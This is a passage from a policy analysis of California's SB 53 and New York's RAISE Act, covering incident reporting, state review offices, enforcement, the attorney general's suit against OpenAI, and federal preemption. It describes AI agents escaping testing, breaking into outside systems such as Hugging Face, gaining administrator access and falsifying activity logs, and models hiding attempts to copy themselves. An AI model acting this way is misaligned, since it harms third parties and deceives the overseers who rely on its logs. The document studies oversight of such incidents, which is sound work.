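| Arnold and Llerena's proposal | Yes | Yes | Possibly, as a failure of safeguards |

The best rule would probably require a developer to report a few clearly defined events, namely any theft of a frontier model's weights, any unauthorised entry by its model into an outsider's system, and any serious loss of control inside the company. The last would still require judgement, but the developer could decide on the other two within hours. Arnold and Llerena's general test is better at catching unforeseen incidents, and a state office could use it to add events to the list by regulation.

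### What the states have done since July

Neither California nor New York is known to have changed its definition since the attack. OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026), but a governor's order cannot change a definition in a statute. In October, state lawmakers questioned AI executives at another hearing and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026).

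*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment on putting SB 53 into practice, concluded that California still needed to ensure the government received enough information about serious incidents. A new bill, the Assure Act, would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). It was still a proposal on 7 December.

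Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the Department of Technology's annual review covers only the definitions that determine which models and companies are subject to the act, not what counts as a critical safety incident. New York's DIGIT has a rule-making power that Davis Wright Tremaine contrasted with California's narrower one. DIGIT could use it to explain what it regards as a deceptive technique or a material increase in risk. It probably could not remove the requirement for death or injury from the other categories, because the legislature wrote that into the statute.

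## What the state offices do with the reports they receive

If the developer whose model falsified its activity logs in March 2027 reports the incident on time, DIGIT has the report by 6 March and Cal OES by 18 March. Each office then has a few sentences about the model's attempt to break into an electricity company's control systems. Both acts require officials to review the report but let the offices decide most of what happens next.

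### Review in California

Developers file reports through a portal that belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of Cal OES. The public can use it too, and Cal OES promises both groups confidentiality.

Cal OES must review every critical safety incident report from a developer. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, sets no deadline for the review and does not define "review". It doesn't require the office to reply, investigate or reach a finding, so reading the report carefully and filing it is probably enough to comply. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to order the developer to switch a model off. If a report is alarming, the most useful thing the office can do is alert someone with more authority, such as the police or a federal agency.

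The recommendations that the Governor of California released in November 2026 would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for containing risks and shutting down their models, and to report more kinds of incident.

Cal OES may review reports from the public but does not have to. Some discretion makes sense, because a public form for AI incidents will probably attract complaints about ordinary chatbot mistakes. But the victim of an attack may notice it before the developer does. Contractors can also use the form, although SB 53's whistleblower provisions don't cover them and the form won't protect them from retaliation. Outsiders have to answer the same questions as developers, including why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Hugging Face could have described the July intrusion in detail, but it did not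 know at first whose agents were responsible, let alone whether they had deceived their developer.

### What each office can ask next

The report on the falsified logs would leave open whether other copies of the model are still running and whether the developer has warned the electricity company. Cal OES can ask, but SB 53 gives it no express power to require an answer, and its narrow rule-making power does not extend to follow-up reports. It could still add optional questions to its form, since the statute lists what the form must include but does not forbid other questions. Adding them would take almost no effort, and the office would learn something if a developer repeatedly left the same question blank.

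DIGIT is in a stronger position because, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it can adopt rules that impose further reporting duties, including a duty to supply "post-critical safety incident information". It could, for example, require a second report after 30 days explaining what caused the incident, how long the developer took to notice it and what the developer had changed since. Such a report would answer several of the questions that Arnold and Llerena thought OpenAI needed to answer for outsiders after the attack on Hugging Face.

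DIGIT is not known to have proposed any rule yet. Hochul announced no specific new rule when she described the office's plans on 21 September, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026). New York agencies normally must allow 60 days for public comment, so an ordinary rule that DIGIT proposed in December could not be in force when the act takes effect on 1 January. New York's first reports will therefore probably be as short as California's.

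The table compares the two offices. Some details of DIGIT's powers come from the Assembly's version of the 2026 rewrite, which the New York State Senate publishes.

| | Cal OES | DIGIT |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports from developers | Must review | Must review |
| Incident reports from the public | May review | May review |
| Further information after a first report | Can ask, but the developer need not amend its report | Can ask, and can make follow-up reports compulsory by rule |
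| Internal-use summaries less often than quarterly | Developer chooses a reasonable schedule | DIGIT must agree to the schedule |
| Who may receive an incident report from the office | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other governmental entities |
| First yearly report | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Charge on developers to fund the work | None in SB 53 | Large frontier developers share the costs |

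### Staff, money and expertise

The original RAISE Act would have given New York's attorney general access to developers' unredacted safety protocols. The final version instead sends reports to an office in the Department of Financial Services, as MultiState explained. That office became part of a larger plan when Governor Hochul announced DIGIT, which is to oversee New York's AI and digital technology laws, including the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026).

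The department is a financial regulator, but some of its experience is relevant to AI safety. Davis Wright Tremaine considers it a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. It also has plenty of practice at obtaining confidential information from large companies. In May 2026 it advised the firms it regulates on the cyber risks of frontier AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026). But this experience mostly concerns how companies protect themselves against hackers, so it is much less help in judging whether a model deceived its own engineers or how close it came to being useful to someone building a biological weapon.

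In September, Hochul named Marc Gilman deputy director of DIGIT, making him its first full-time employee (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer who was general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and has taught at Fordham's law school. His background is well suited to setting up a filing system, but other people will be needed to interpret models' activity logs. Technology and cybersecurity staff from elsewhere in the department were already helping in September, and the office expected to hire more people full-time. Kaitlin Asrow, the department's acting superintendent, said it was building a process to examine companies' safety frameworks and emerging risks, according to FingerLakes1.com.

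New York's funding should help DIGIT hire. The office can recover its costs from some of the richest companies in the world, so it can grow without competing with schools and hospitals for money. Hochul did not specify what the companies would owe, so the size of DIGIT's budget is unknown. Cal OES has no such income under SB 53, and its reporting page gives no figures for staff or spending.

California's reviewers also have more background in cybersecurity than in AI. State law makes the Integration Center's response team the "primary unit to lead cyber threat detection, reporting, and response", according to FindLaw, and in an August statement the Governor of California (2026) described an expansion of the center's role as a hub for cyber threat information. That background suits an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where the immediate questions are what the intruder reached and how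 to get it out.

Cal OES has hired at least one specialist in AI policy, Michael Chen, who previously worked at Oxford on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November report about SB 53. Two others on the report's list of contributors now work at AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the California Report of 2025, is at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the advisers, is at OpenAI. States will find it hard to recruit such people because the companies want the same small group of experts and can pay them far more.

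Outside experts could fill some of the gap. Governor Newsom convened four to advise on the November recommendations: Jason Goldman, formerly of Google and Twitter, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. But they advised on policy, and the state will need different help to assess an incident. Two recent Californian laws may provide it. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Newsom has ordered agencies to speed up work on both.

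New York's new research center at Binghamton University is to bring together more than 80 scientists, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reported that the scientists will study whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them and whether they can produce dangerous results.

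The offices may have difficulty showing these experts a confidential report. SB 53 lists only government bodies as recipients of incident reports, so Cal OES would probably want to put an outside scientist under contract before sharing one. DIGIT may find it easier to share reports with Binghamton. Because Binghamton is a state university, DIGIT could argue that the university is a "governmental entity" allowed to receive them, although the RAISE Act does not define the term.

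### Sorting the reports

If more than a few reports arrive, the offices will have to decide which ones deserve attention. The Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues includes the sorting of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Like the earlier California Report, it treats the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policies.

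To serve this purpose, the reviewer of each report should ask whether anyone needs a warning now and, separately, whether the event would have surprised a well-informed person the day before. Sorting reports only by how much harm has occurred, as an emergency service naturally would, is right for deciding whom to call tonight. But if nobody had been hurt, it would put a report from which officials could learn something new, the kind Arnold and Llerena valued most, last.

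Reports are also more useful when someone compares them. Suppose three developers each report a model that hid its attempts to copy itself. Each company might reasonably treat its own case as a fault in one training run. Only an office that sees all three reports can tell that the problem is more general, which is perhaps the best reason to send them to a state office. This works only if the reports contain enough detail to compare, so the problem with the four-item form matters here too. The office may also need help judging whether the cases are alike, and Singer and colleagues concluded that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI models.

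### The yearly reports

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Cal OES must leave out of the report anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. The public should be able to obtain the annual report, because the exemption from public-records law covers the individual incident reports and doesn't mention the annual one.

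A total hides individual cases when there are many of them, as with car accidents. Reported AI incidents are likely to be few, because very few companies have trained a frontier model and the legal definition of an incident is narrow. If the report recorded a single incident, in which a model deceived its developer during internal use, readers who follow AI news could probably guess the company. Cal OES could prevent this by omitting the kind of incident and the mention of internal use, but readers would then learn little more than that one incident had occurred.

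Competing developers can infer more from the total than the public can. If the total is two and a company filed one of the reports, it knows that a competitor filed the other. Statisticians who publish health data often withhold small counts for this sort of reason, but if Cal OES did the same, its report could be blank for years.

A total of zero would be even harder to interpret. It could mean that nothing serious happened, that developers decided their incidents fell outside the definition, or that they ignored the law. Cal OES already holds that the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify, so its first report may well omit the best-known AI incident of 2026.

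Widening the definition of an incident would also help here. With a hundred incidents from several companies, Cal OES could publish how many involved deception, how long developers typically took to notice them and which safeguards failed most often, without exposing anyone. A yearly report of zero incidents would be more informative if it also included how many reports the office received from the public, how many it rejected for not meeting the definition, and how many companies sent internal-use summaries. SB 53 does not require these figures, but its section on the yearly report does not seem to rule them out.

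New York's report will start a year later and should be better. Besides anonymised incidents, DIGIT must include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, any changes it recommends to the act, and other relevant developments. DIGIT could therefore discuss a public event like the Hugging Face attack by name and explain whether the law should have covered it.

Both reports will be slow. The incident from March 2027 would not appear until January 2028, about ten months later. Both states' reports would include it, with nothing to show that it was the same incident, so anyone who added the two totals would count it twice.

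### Secrecy or scrutiny

The case for keeping individual reports confidential is strongest for technical details. A report that explains how a model got past its monitoring is useful to anyone who wants to make another model do the same, and the developer may need weeks to fix the weakness. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. Aviation has long relied on this, with a confidential system through which pilots can report their own mistakes. Candour matters even though the state laws make incident reports compulsory, because the developer decides whether an ambiguous event counts as deception or materially increases catastrophic risk. A company that expects to see its report in the newspapers will be tempted to decide that the event doesn't qualify.

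Secrecy, however, makes it impossible for outsiders to judge whether the system works. If Cal OES misunderstood a report or left it unread for a month, probably nobody outside government would find out. Publicity also produces information that a confidential report would not. Anthropic's review of its old evaluations and METR's investigation both followed OpenAI's public announcement, and probably neither would have happened if OpenAI had only sent Cal OES four answers in confidence.

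The case for publicity seems stronger once the immediate danger has passed, at least for the basic facts. The state could name the company and give the type and date of the incident while withholding the method. Some companies would then report fewer borderline cases, but clearer definitions would reduce this problem by leaving less to the company's judgement.

Cal OES may already have some room to do this. An exemption from public-records law lets an office refuse a request for a report, but does not by itself forbid the office from speaking publicly about it. A cautious official would still hesitate to name a company that had filed through a portal described as confidential. Under the present law, Cal OES could more safely send important reports to the Legislature, which it may do without waiting for the yearly summary. Legislators could then at least check how the office had handled them.

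### Passing reports to other states

Suppose the electricity company in the example is in Ohio, which has no law like SB 53. California's list of permitted recipients includes the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which most naturally means California's own. Cal OES could send the report to the federal government, but would probably have to rely on federal officials to alert Ohio.

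New York's wording is broader. DIGIT can choose to share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other governmental entities, while SB 53 does not list the summaries among the documents that California may pass on. When deciding whether to share, DIGIT can consider how severe the incident was, whether the risk continues and whether agencies need to coordinate. It could warn Ohio directly, and it could tell Cal OES about the falsified logs on 6 March, at least 12 days before California's own deadline.

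*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposed making this sharing routine. Financial regulators already have a platform that could give states a secure channel for confidential AI safety reports, and the proposal takes advantage of DIGIT being part of a financial regulator. Narayan was particularly concerned with risks that arise before a model's release, and a shared platform would be well suited to reports about them. Officials can pass on an urgent warning by telephone, but they need a secure place to collect quarterly summaries from several developers so that officials in different states can compare them.

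One difficulty is that Cal OES is an emergency office, so California would have to arrange access to a system that exists for financial regulators, and it would still lack clear authority to contribute its own reports. A more serious difficulty is that New York can exempt a report from its own public-records law but not from Ohio's. A journalist who was refused the report in Albany might request it in Columbus. Encryption would not prevent this, so each state that joined would need a law or a binding agreement that protected the documents. It would be wiser to start with two or three states whose laws already protect them than to give all fifty access at once.

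Some incident reports could also start going to federal authorities instead of the states. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explained that California, New York and Illinois all let developers meet some of their duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard. New York would require a developer using this option to send DIGIT a copy of each incident report when it sent the original to federal authorities. SB 53 has no such requirement. If Cal OES accepted a federal standard that did not provide for copies, it could stop receiving reports from every developer that followed that standard. However, the office does not have to accept any federal standard, and it could refuse one that did not give California the reports.

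## Enforcing the duties in court

In each state, only the attorney general can seek penalties against a developer for hiding an incident or breaking its own safety framework, and must sue and prove the breach in court. Cal OES and DIGIT cannot issue these fines themselves. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face in November 2026, but under much older laws.

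### Who can sue, and for what

In either state, a large frontier developer can face a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish a required document or send it to the state
- makes a false or misleading statement that the act forbids
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to follow its own safety framework

California's penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. New York's is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. It is unclear what counts as a later violation. If the attorney general sues over five missing documents at once, a court might treat four of them as later violations, or it might reserve the higher penalty for a company that breaks the law again after losing a case.

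California's list of breaches that carry a penalty seems to omit developers' duty to keep the unredacted text of their published documents for five years. It is therefore unclear whether a developer could be penalized for destroying that text, which could be the best evidence that the developer had used a redaction to hide something embarrassing.

Private parties cannot sue under the RAISE Act. SB 53 has nearly the same effect, because only the attorney general can recover its civil penalties. Even if SB 53 had required OpenAI to report the July attack and the company had not done so, Hugging Face could not have sued for the penalty, only for its own losses under ordinary law. SB 53 does let employees sue a developer that retaliates against them for making a protected report.

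### The penalties compared with revenue

The table compares the maximum penalties with the annual revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold and of one that earns $50 billion.

| Penalty | Company earning $500 million | Company earning $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.2% of revenue, or about 18 hours' income | 0.002%, or about 11 minutes' income |
| $3 million | 0.6%, or about 53 hours' income | 0.006%, or about 32 minutes' income |

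A company can commit several violations in a year. Suppose that it sends neither state any of its four quarterly internal-use summaries and releases three models without transparency reports. That makes seven violations in each state. California could seek up to $7 million. New York could seek up to $19 million if every violation after the first counts as a later one:

$1 million + (6 × $3 million) = $19 million

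The combined $26 million would be 5.2% of the smaller company's revenue, while the larger company would earn that much in less than five hours.

These sums are too small to deter a rich company that expects to gain from breaking the law. If a new model will bring in $10 million a day, and the tests promised in the company's framework would delay it by a week, skipping them is worth up to $70 million in earlier sales. California's penalty for that one violation would be at most $1 million. The European Union's AI Act lets regulators fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company earning $50 billion, the limit would be $1.5 billion.

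SB 53 ties the amount of a penalty to the severity of the violation, so a court could impose a small one for a late document even under a higher maximum. The trade associations that opposed the act reasonably worried about heavy fines for paperwork errors, and this rule should ease that worry. A maximum based on revenue would preserve the court's flexibility and give the largest companies more reason to comply. The low cap does less harm if a lawsuit also brings bad publicity or a court order restricting the company, and Bonta's case against OpenAI could bring both.

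### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta's office announced in September 2026 that it was formally investigating the attack on Hugging Face. On 30 September it served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. The office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

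Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) summarised the accusation as knowingly developing and testing advanced models without enough safeguards and monitoring to protect the public.

California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured people that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. In the weeks before the attack, according to the complaint, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and that the company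 "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

Much of the dispute concerns whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable", arguing that the company knew the models were dangerous and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered that the state seemed to be singling out the company for a problem that all the leading developers had found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

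Pusateri has a point about fairness, since Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models in testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. But the fairness argument could also hurt OpenAI, because a company should plan for a danger that its whole industry recognises. OpenAI's best reply may be that developers understood the problem less well in July than they do now. Anthropic's experience suggests this, because it found its own intrusions only after OpenAI announced the attack.

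#### The legal grounds

The first ground is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state can win by proving any one of the three. The law covers much more than competition between companies, and a statement that is likely to deceive the public can be fraudulent under it even if the company did not intend to deceive.

The second ground is public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. In a typical case, such as a polluted river, the harm continues until someone cleans it up. An attack that ended in July doesn't fit this pattern well, so Bonta has to show that OpenAI's testing remains dangerous. He argues that another loss of control could threaten any product or service that relies on a computer system or internet connection. The alleged history of more than 80 incidents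 helps his case because it makes the attack look less like an isolated accident.

Neither the complaint's caption nor its introduction mentions SB 53, and news reports of the case name only the two older grounds. The penalties Bonta wants also suggest that he is not suing under SB 53. Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that he is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which is the Unfair Competition Law's maximum. SB 53 allows up to $1 million. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because the state can prove an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law by proving that a company broke another law.

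The choice of older laws makes sense because SB 53 does not forbid careless testing, and Cal OES had already told lawmakers that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. SB 53's penalty section also provides only for money, whereas Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also wants OpenAI to return improperly obtained money and surrender profits from any violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

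Some of the allegations resemble breaches of SB 53. If the "internal policies" include the framework that OpenAI published under the act, ignoring them could be a violation. The assurances about strict control could also be a violation if they were materially misleading about catastrophic risk. But Bonta would have to deal with the qualifications in OpenAI's framework and with SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. His theory under the older laws avoids both issues.

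#### How $2,500 can become a large sum

The total penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the maximum would be small:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If it instead counted each of 100,000 customers who had received a misleading assurance about safety, the maximum would be very large:

100,000 × 2 × $2,500 = $500 million

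Neither count comes from the complaint, and a judge can set a penalty below the maximum. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and the state's false-advertising law for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. A company that misled a great many people could therefore owe far more under the older law than under SB 53, though the attorney general would first have to prove that it misled them.

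### A private lawsuit under the same law

Four days before Bonta's suit, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes the attack on Hugging Face as one of many. Its other examples include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, and an agent that got round a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. The nonprofits want the court to halt development of AI models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

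Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, and they cannot collect civil penalties. The California Supreme Court made the loss requirement easier for organisations to meet in 2023, when it ruled in a case against the insurer Aetna that staff time spent responding to an unlawful practice could be enough. The plaintiffs must still persuade a judge that stopping five companies' work is a proportionate remedy, and they seem unlikely to succeed when a narrower order about testing could address the same incidents.

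The Unfair Competition Law might also let private groups enforce SB 53 indirectly. A plaintiff who has lost money or property, as the law requires, can sometimes sue over the breach of another law that gives private parties no right to sue. A nonprofit that met this requirement could ask a court to order a developer to publish a missing transparency report. SB 53 expressly reserves only the civil penalties for the attorney general, which leaves room for such an order, though the developer would argue that the Legislature left all enforcement to the attorney general.

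### More than 80 incidents, and 27 made public

According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to Bonta's office but had publicly disclosed 27. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had not told the public about roughly two-thirds of them.

The incident counts may not cover the same kind of event. At his press conference, Bonta described 80 incidents "involving loss of control and access to third-party networks and websites", according to a CNBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026). The complaint's introduction describes them more broadly, as times when OpenAI lost control during testing. An agent that escaped its test environment but never entered an outsider's system would fit only the complaint's description. The count also depends on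 whether hundreds of agents acting together are one incident or many. The public total also changed over time, as CBS News showed in *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

OpenAI responded that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity". It cited its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, its warnings to affected organisations, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying and disclosing further cases. It also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. In the statement as Smalley quoted it, OpenAI neither confirmed nor disputed the numbers.

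SB 53 does not require public notice of incidents, so publishing only some of them does not by itself violate it. The omissions would matter legally if OpenAI had led people to believe that its public list was complete, or if the unpublished incidents contradicted its assurances about oversight. No court has yet decided whether either is true. Nor has a judge made a finding on the figure of more than 80, which is Bonta's account of what the company told his investigators.

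### What a subpoena can and cannot obtain

A subpoena can cover much more than a report under SB 53. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a subpoena that defines the July intrusion to include any incident that month in which the company's models or agents gained unauthorised access to a device, network, account or database. This covers incidents in which nobody was hurt and the models did not deceive OpenAI. Alabama could demand this information without an AI safety act because the office is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer protection laws.

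But an attorney general has to know roughly what to ask for. Alabama's definition stops at the end of July and would not cover the German website that OpenAI's agents reportedly hijacked in May. California sent its subpoena 11 weeks after the attack ended, and Bonta's office had a reason to send it only because Hugging Face and OpenAI had disclosed the attack. If SB 53 had required developers to report every serious loss of control within 15 days, the state could have noticed a pattern before July, provided some of the incidents had happened by then and OpenAI had recognised them.

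A company can also resist a subpoena. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to the complaint, the company mostly sent material already public, including "self-serving blog posts", along with some redacted messages to outsiders. Some of the redactions may be legitimate, for example to protect another company's security. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, which suggests that it will dispute Bonta's account. The attorney general can ask a court to enforce an investigative subpoena, but that takes time. A lawsuit gives both sides broader powers to demand evidence from each other.

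Routine reporting would also answer part of OpenAI's complaint that the state has singled it out. Officials cannot learn from a subpoena to OpenAI how often Google or Anthropic loses control of agents, so they cannot tell whether more than 80 incidents is unusual. If every developer had to report the same kinds of event, officials could compare the companies and then use subpoenas to investigate the most worrying cases. They would still need subpoenas to check whether the reports were complete, because a developer that hides an incident from the public may hide it from Cal OES too.

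An outside monitor with access to the laboratory would reduce reliance on both methods. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California proposed independent monitors two days after Bonta sued OpenAI, in the package that included emergency shutdowns. A monitor could tell officials about a problem while the company still had the relevant records and its staff remembered what they had done.

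### New York's AI unit and the first penalties

New York's attorney general announced an AI unit on 17 November, the day after California filed its case. The timing is useful because the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and only the attorney general can seek its penalties of up to $3 million. If DIGIT promptly gives the attorney general the reports and summaries it receives, New York could investigate a suspicious omission without waiting for a company or journalist to reveal it.

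New York's attorney general could also enforce the RAISE Act through an older law, Section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, which allows suits against businesses that repeatedly or persistently act fraudulently or illegally. A court can order such businesses to stop, so a developer that kept releasing models without transparency reports might have to publish them as well as pay a fine.

No penalty under SB 53, or lawsuit seeking one, had become public by early December 2026. New York cannot yet penalise anyone under the RAISE Act because the Act's duties have not begun.

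## Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress could override both laws before a court has imposed a penalty under either. Republican leaders have tried to block state AI laws since the spring of 2025, and President Trump has ordered his administration to fight them in court and through federal funding. As of early December 2026, these efforts had not removed any duty from SB 53 or the RAISE Act. But the proposals have become more serious. The early ones would have freed developers from state rules without requiring anything in return, while those since June 2026 would require developers to send many of the same reports to the federal government.

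### Five ways to defeat a state law

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Congress can override state laws most directly by passing an act with a clause that forbids states to regulate a subject, which is called express preemption. Courts then decide which state laws the clause covers, and their decisions can depend heavily on small differences in wording.

Federal law can also displace state law without a clause saying so. Under conflict preemption, a state law gives way if a company cannot obey both it and a federal law, or if the state law obstructs what Congress meant to achieve. For example, if a federal rule made the results of a government weapons test secret, it would override a state requirement that the developer summarise them in its transparency report. SB 53 avoids most conflicts of this kind by letting developers redact what other laws require them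 to withhold.

Under field preemption, federal regulation of a subject can be so thorough that courts infer Congress left no room for state rules, even ones that agree with the federal rules. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down part of Arizona's immigration law on this ground because Congress had already created a complete system for registering foreign nationals. No comparable federal system exists for AI developers, so the field preemption argument against the state laws is weak today.

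Even when Congress has passed no law, courts infer from its power over interstate commerce that states may not favour local businesses over outsiders, or burden trade between states clearly out of proportion to the local benefit. SB 53 and the RAISE Act treat a developer in Texas the same as a local one. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a Californian ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of those pigs. Since California can in effect regulate how farmers in other states house their pigs, it can probably also require reports from AI companies.

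Free speech is a more promising ground for a challenge. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, not just its power to silence them. Courts readily uphold duties to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about a product, but they are more suspicious when a state makes a company express an opinion. In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two such duties. One required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The other required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce that risk.

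A developer could argue that a safety framework resembles these assessments, because how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe is partly a judgement, unlike a fact such as its release date. California could answer that the 2024 rulings concerned opinions about lawful speech, whereas SB 53 deals with weapons, hacking and loss of control, and lets each developer set its own thresholds. California's argument seems stronger, though the outcome is uncertain. A challenge to the incident reports and internal-use summaries looks much weaker, because these go to officials in confidence, like many other regulatory filings.

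### What an executive order can do

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, because the Constitution gives supremacy to federal laws and treaties, not to the president's instructions. An order tells federal agencies how to use their existing powers. It can direct government lawyers to challenge a state law in court, but they must still persuade a judge. It can also ask an agency to write a rule that displaces state law, but the agency needs authority from Congress. A developer that stopped filing with Cal OES because of a presidential order could not use the order as a defence if California sued.

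### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the ban covered laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to adopt. Senators later tied the ban to federal broadband money, partly because the budget procedure they were using allows only provisions that affect spending or revenue. A compromise to shorten the ban to five years failed.

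On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Ted Cruz, its main Senate champion, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose, so the margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Some senators objected to this moratorium, which covered state laws on child safety and consumer protection as well as frontier models, and might have accepted a narrower one.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act was law yet. The moratorium would have let the states pass them but not enforce them, so a developer could have ignored every deadline without risking a penalty. The bill contained no federal reporting requirements to replace the states' requirements.

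### The defence bill

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, this time through the bill that authorises defence spending. Congress passes that bill every year, which makes it a good place to attach measures that would struggle to pass alone. Trump publicly called for a single federal standard, and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise looked for a way to add preemption. Leaders never agreed on a text, so it is impossible to know exactly how the measure would have affected SB 53. Democrats objected, as did some Republicans, including several governors. Negotiators left preemption out of the final bill, which they released in December, less than four weeks before SB 53 took effect.

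### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed his order on 11 December 2025. It called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and pursued it in several ways.

The order required the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws on grounds such as burdening interstate commerce or conflicting with existing federal rules. It also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the state laws it considered onerous. The department had to look for laws that might force developers to disclose or report information in breach of the First Amendment. An obvious comparison is SB 53, which requires developers to disclose safety information. Listing a law has no legal force, but it flags the law for the task force and exposes the state to the order's funding conditions.

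Those conditions applied first to a $42 billion broadband programme. States with listed laws would, as far as federal law allowed, lose access to money left over after they had paid to build networks. Other agencies had to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws while they received the money. This was the only part of the order that might have suspended SB 53 without a court ruling or a new rule, and California would have had to agree to it. Congress controls the terms of federal grants, so a state could sue over a condition that Congress had not authorised.

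The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. Such a standard could have applied directly to the documents SB 53 requires. But Congress created the commission to regulate communications and has never clearly given it power over the safety of AI models.

A draft of Trump's executive order on state AI laws, which leaked in November 2025, criticised California's law for relying on speculation about catastrophic risk. The signed order named only a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. It also asked for a legislative proposal, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating the development of AI models.

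Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed its own frontier AI law in 2026. Neither California nor New York is known to have agreed to suspend its law in return for money.

### The lawsuits

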